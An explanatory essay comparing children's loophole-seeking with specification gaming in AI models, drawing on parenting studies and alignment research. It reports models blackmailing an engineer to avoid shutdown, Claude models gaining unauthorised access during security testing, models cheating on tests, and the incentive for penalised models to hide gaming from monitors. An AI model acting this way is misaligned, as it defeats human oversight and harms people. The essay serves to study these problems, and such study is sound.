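More precise wording reduces gaming in both children and AI systems because it leaves fewer loopholes. If Ullman had told his son to switch the tablet off and hand it over, the boy could not have kept watching without disobeying. This is the best example of a shared mechanism, since closing a loophole works whether or not the child or system understood the instruction's purpose.

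Tightening the rules does not reliably stop gaming in children or AI systems. Gans's son found a way around the new rule about training pants, and the small model that Mou and colleagues trained on simulated laws was still finding gaps after more than 100 rounds of patching. Strict instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on Zhong and colleagues' contradictory puzzles, but made much less difference on contradictory software tasks.

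Careful wording can also come too late to correct behaviour that has already been learned. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained small language models on flawed examples and then tried to correct the flaw with an instruction at the time of use. In one experiment, a model had learned to agree with users about maths problems even when the users were wrong. The researchers tried seven warnings that the user might be mistaken, and the best reduced the agreement only slightly. Careful wording may do equally little for a parent who has laughed at loopholes for a year, because the child has already learned that loopholes work.

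### Asking for the spirit in writing

Someone who can't close every gap in a set of rules can add a general instruction to follow the rules' purpose. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement of the October 2026 version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

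The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values, and OpenAI calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. For example, a developer might tell a homework helper to give hints but no answers. A student who asks for "a hint that contains the whole answer" is using a loophole in that rule, and a model that respects the developer's purpose should not provide one.

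Some instructions are also easier to override than others. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that instructions at the highest level, called root, come only from the Spec itself. A user can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override the weakest principles, called guidelines.

Mowshowitz welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every likely reading, or ask. It also must not get around a ban by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, the way a child might send a little brother to fetch the cookies.

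The Spec also warns against too much interpretation. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a father asks a household robot to put the tablet away, the robot should not give it to charity because it thinks he would, on reflection, prefer his son to read. It may suggest the idea, but the father decides. OpenAI wants models to read OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec, in the same way, so a model should not use a gap in the Spec's wording to defeat the Spec's purpose.

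An instruction to follow the spirit of a rule works only on someone who can recognise that spirit and is willing to follow it. Most children have heard "you know what I meant" many times, and some keep using loopholes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

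Developers therefore have to train models to follow such a document. Anthropic reports that teaching models the content of their spec helps them generalize better from later alignment training.

### Punishment and supervision

Punishing gaming makes it less attractive, but it also gives a child or a model a reason to hide it. Suppose a model earns 1 point each time it games a task, and training takes away 5 points whenever a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches half of all cases, the model loses 1.5 points per case on average. If the model hides its gaming and the monitor catches only one case in ten, the model gains half a point on average, and training will reinforce both the gaming and the hiding. The same reasoning applies to a child who hides a mess in the closet.

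Gaming by models may be getting harder to catch. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. A penalty based on a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model doesn't write down.

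The equivalent worry with children is that they will behave only while someone is watching. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, distinguishes two kinds of obedience in young children. A child showing committed compliance takes on the parent's aim wholeheartedly and carries on without reminders, while one showing situational compliance cooperates but needs the parent to keep prompting.

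Kochanska's team measures this by filming parents and children during a "do" task, in which the parent asks the child to put away toys, and a "don't" task, in which the child must not touch some attractive toys. Observers then code the child's response in each short segment of the recording. Children who show more committed compliance are more likely to keep to the rules when left alone with the forbidden toys, while situational compliance is a much weaker predictor.

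Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one task after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The result was somewhat like that of a parent reminding a child who needs supervision, but the model may have responded to what the line implied about the task rather than to being reminded.

Force may also make children less willing to adopt their parents' values, but this seems to depend on the relationship. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children’s representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, followed 102 families in the American Midwest. When the children were four and a half, observers watched each parent with the child during 10 minutes of toy cleanup and 65 minutes in which the child had to keep away from tempting objects, and coded how forcefully the parent controlled the child.

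At age 8, the children described how far they could trust and rely on each parent. When the children were 10 and 12, the researchers measured whether they accepted adult values, how kind and cooperative they were, and how they responded to their parents. Forceful control was linked to poorer results only among children who had a more negative view of that parent. This held for both mothers and fathers. A second study, which began with 200 families, found the same pattern for mothers but not for fathers.

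These studies didn't assign parents to be strict or gentle, so they can't show that force caused the difference. A difficult child may provoke more force and also end up trusting the parent less. The second study partly controlled for this by measuring how easily the children became angry at eight months.

Herbert and colleagues think that children who distrust a parent see even mild control as hostile and arbitrary. If so, a child who thinks the ban on sweets is spiteful will resent it, and will presumably have fewer qualms about switching to gummy bears. Motives make no difference to the agent in the boat race, because a penalty lowers its score regardless. A language model can represent its developers' motives, but it is unknown whether this affects how it responds to penalties. Children and models share the incentive to hide, but resentment may matter only for children.

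### Explaining the purpose to children

Induction is psychologists' term for explaining to a child why an act is wrong, especially by pointing out how it affects someone else. Martin Hoffman, who developed the idea, argued that induction leads children to adopt a moral rule as their own, whereas threats mainly teach them to avoid punishment. Much of the supporting evidence consists of correlations between how parents discipline their children and how the children turn out. These correlations may arise partly because parents find it easier to reason with a child who is already cooperative.

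An explanation can clear up an honest misunderstanding, but it can also change what a child wants, which matters more for loopholes. Ullman's son already knew that his father wanted him to stop watching, but he might not have known why. If the reason was to save the battery for a call with his grandmother, he might have wanted to save it too.

Stories are another way to give reasons. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* examined whether stories about honesty make preschoolers more honest, and whether adding a direct appeal helps. According to the title, the stories can promote honesty, but the paper describes the existing evidence for this popular method as limited and controversial.

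### Teaching principles to a model

Anthropic has tested reasons and stories on its own models. In 2025, its researchers found that AI models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

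Researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like the ones in the test and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful act. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for avoiding the act, and training on these worked far better.

Next, they trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. Although these conversations were quite unlike the test, training on them matched the best result from the test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The table lists the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

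| Training data | Harmful responses in the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | About 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 85 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

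Claude produced the advice by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The last row shows that without the rewriting, the training barely helped. Rewriting may have improved more than the reasons given in the advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Together with the results from the test-like dilemmas, though, it suggests that examples of good conduct teach a model little on their own.

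The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Similarly, a child who learns only that the tablet must go in a drawer may follow that rule and still find a loophole in the bedtime rule.

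Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories described the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Children and models may both learn from stories, but probably in different ways. The researchers suspect that when Claude's safety training doesn't cover a situation, it falls back on what it learned about how AIs behave from ordinary text, including a lot of science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Good stories may work by changing what sort of AI character the model plays by default. A preschooler who hears about an honest boy already has their own wishes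 and doesn't have to work out what sort of character to play.

Principles may have one advantage for both children and AI systems, because a reason can cover cases that a list of forbidden acts leaves out. A child who is warned about the stove and knows that hot things burn can work out that an iron is dangerous too. But a parent may explain this once, whereas Anthropic changed the model by training it on millions of words. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods worked so well.

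### How far such training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* doesn't show that explaining a rule's purpose stops specification gaming. Blackmail breaks ordinary moral rules, so a model can recognise it as wrong without working out what a particular user meant. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would keep a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged this. Developers would still have to make the rewards consistent with the principles.

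There is also reason to doubt how widely the lessons apply. In December 2026, Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, because training on reasons can carry over better than training on test-like cases and still leave many situations uncovered.

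Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents earlier that year in which Claude models, during security testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed its own security failures, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the models in at least some of these incidents had presumably learned the principles and still put the task first.

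### Permission to deceive in a game

In the mathematical model of loopholes, a child who faces no penalty for refusing has no use for a loophole, so giving permission might seem likely to stop children from being sly. Chadmen Tan, Xiao Pan Ding and Gail Heyman tested a related idea in *The Permission Paradox* (2026), three studies with 279 children in Singapore aged three to six. Children deceived less once they had permission, though the researchers had expected them to deceive more.

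*Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a game in which a child hid a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always lifted the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the sticker only by pointing to the empty cup.

Before the game, the experimenter told half of the children that giving a wrong answer is usually bad but that the rules of this game allowed it, ending with "in this game you can say whatever you want to win." The other children heard nothing about this. Children in both groups went on to deceive the experimenter 60 to 80 per cent of the time, so permission made them only somewhat more honest.

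The strength of the results varied across the three studies. In the first, with 124 children, those with permission deceived less. The second, with 99 children, found no significant difference in the analysis the researchers had planned, though one appeared when they adjusted for how often each child had deceived during practice. They committed to that adjustment before the third study, and the difference appeared again. This makes the third study more convincing than the second, but it had only 56 children.

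Tan and colleagues think that moral concerns persist even in a game. The word "bad" may have reminded children that lying is wrong, or they may have suspected a secret test of honesty. Hedrih suggests instead that permission made the children think the experimenter now expected a lie, so telling the truth would have been the cleverer move.

That would be a double bluff, which some four-year-olds managed in the coin game, where the opponent didn't always believe them. But the experimenter in the sticker game always believed the child, so every honest answer lost the child a sticker. Children who were honest only to win should soon have noticed and changed tactics. A gap between the groups that closed after the first few rounds would support the rival explanation, while a lasting gap would favour a moral one.

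Neither explanation shows that permission would reduce loopholes, because the children in this game told an outright falsehood that the rules allowed, while a child who uses a loophole is trying to get around a rule.

### Asking a model to cheat during training

Developers have found a use for something like permission. Suppose a model learns to write programs from examples. One example asks for a program that adds two numbers and includes a single test, in which 2 and 3 should give 5. The example's answer ignores the numbers and always returns 5. A model that trains on many such examples learns to cheat when people ask for ordinary programs.

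Wichers and colleagues kept the bad answers in the training data but added an instruction to the requests, for example to write code that would pass only the one test shown. After training, they asked for programs without the instruction. The models cheated less and wrote more correct programs than models trained on the same answers without the instruction. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

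Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer an appropriate response, so training is less likely to change how the model handles ordinary requests. Similarly, a girl whose father praises her for shoving toys under the bed after he asked her to tidy up may learn that this counts as tidying. If he had asked her to hide the toys before visitors arrived, the same praise would not mislead her about tidying.

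The method can be sensitive to wording. For the model that agreed with users too readily, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." All of these experiments trained models on example answers, whereas much reward hacking arises when models learn by trial and error to earn a reward.

Inoculation may also stop one fault from spreading to others. In emergent misalignment, training a model in one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. A separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time," describes training a model on insecure code with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When the instruction was removed after training, the model did not show the wider misconduct.

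But the model had still learned the misconduct. Telling it "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct out, and instructions that mentioned writing code, even secure code, also did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. It also cites a post by Maxime Riché and nielsrolf arguing that such effects confound the results of inoculation. A model may have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training, and then almost any change to the prompt would appear to fix it.

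That can't be the whole explanation for the coding results. Wichers and colleagues also added irrelevant instructions during training, such as not to use a particular programming language, and these worked much worse than instructions to cheat.

Removing bad examples instead of labelling them often fails. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's answers. For two of the traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a test scenario, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the prompts left the trait in place, but replacing the answers with a different model's removed it. Something in the remaining answers evidently passed the trait on, though the researchers don't know exactly what.

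### Why the two kinds of permission differ

Inoculation and the sticker game both seem to show that permission improves behavior. However, Tan and colleagues counted lies while the permission was in force, whereas the inoculation experiments measured how models behaved after the instruction was removed.

While the instruction is in force, models tend to respond in the opposite way from the children. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that produced the most bad behavior before training generally worked best for inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat. The models were also asked to misbehave, whereas the children were only told that they were free to.

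The causes probably differ too. Permission may have made the children think about right and wrong or about what the experimenter expected. Inoculation changes what a model learns from a bad example, even if the model has no moral concerns. We therefore can't use the sticker game as evidence that inoculation will work on models, or inoculation as a reason to give children permission to lie.

A closer comparison would test children after the permission had ended. Researchers could have two groups practise the same successful deceptions in a game, telling one group beforehand that bluffing was part of the game and letting the other discover that it worked. The next day, an uninvolved adult could ask each child to tidy a room, then leave the child alone. If the children given permission hid fewer toys under the rug than the others, the permission would have limited what they learned from the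 game, as the added instruction seems to do for a model.
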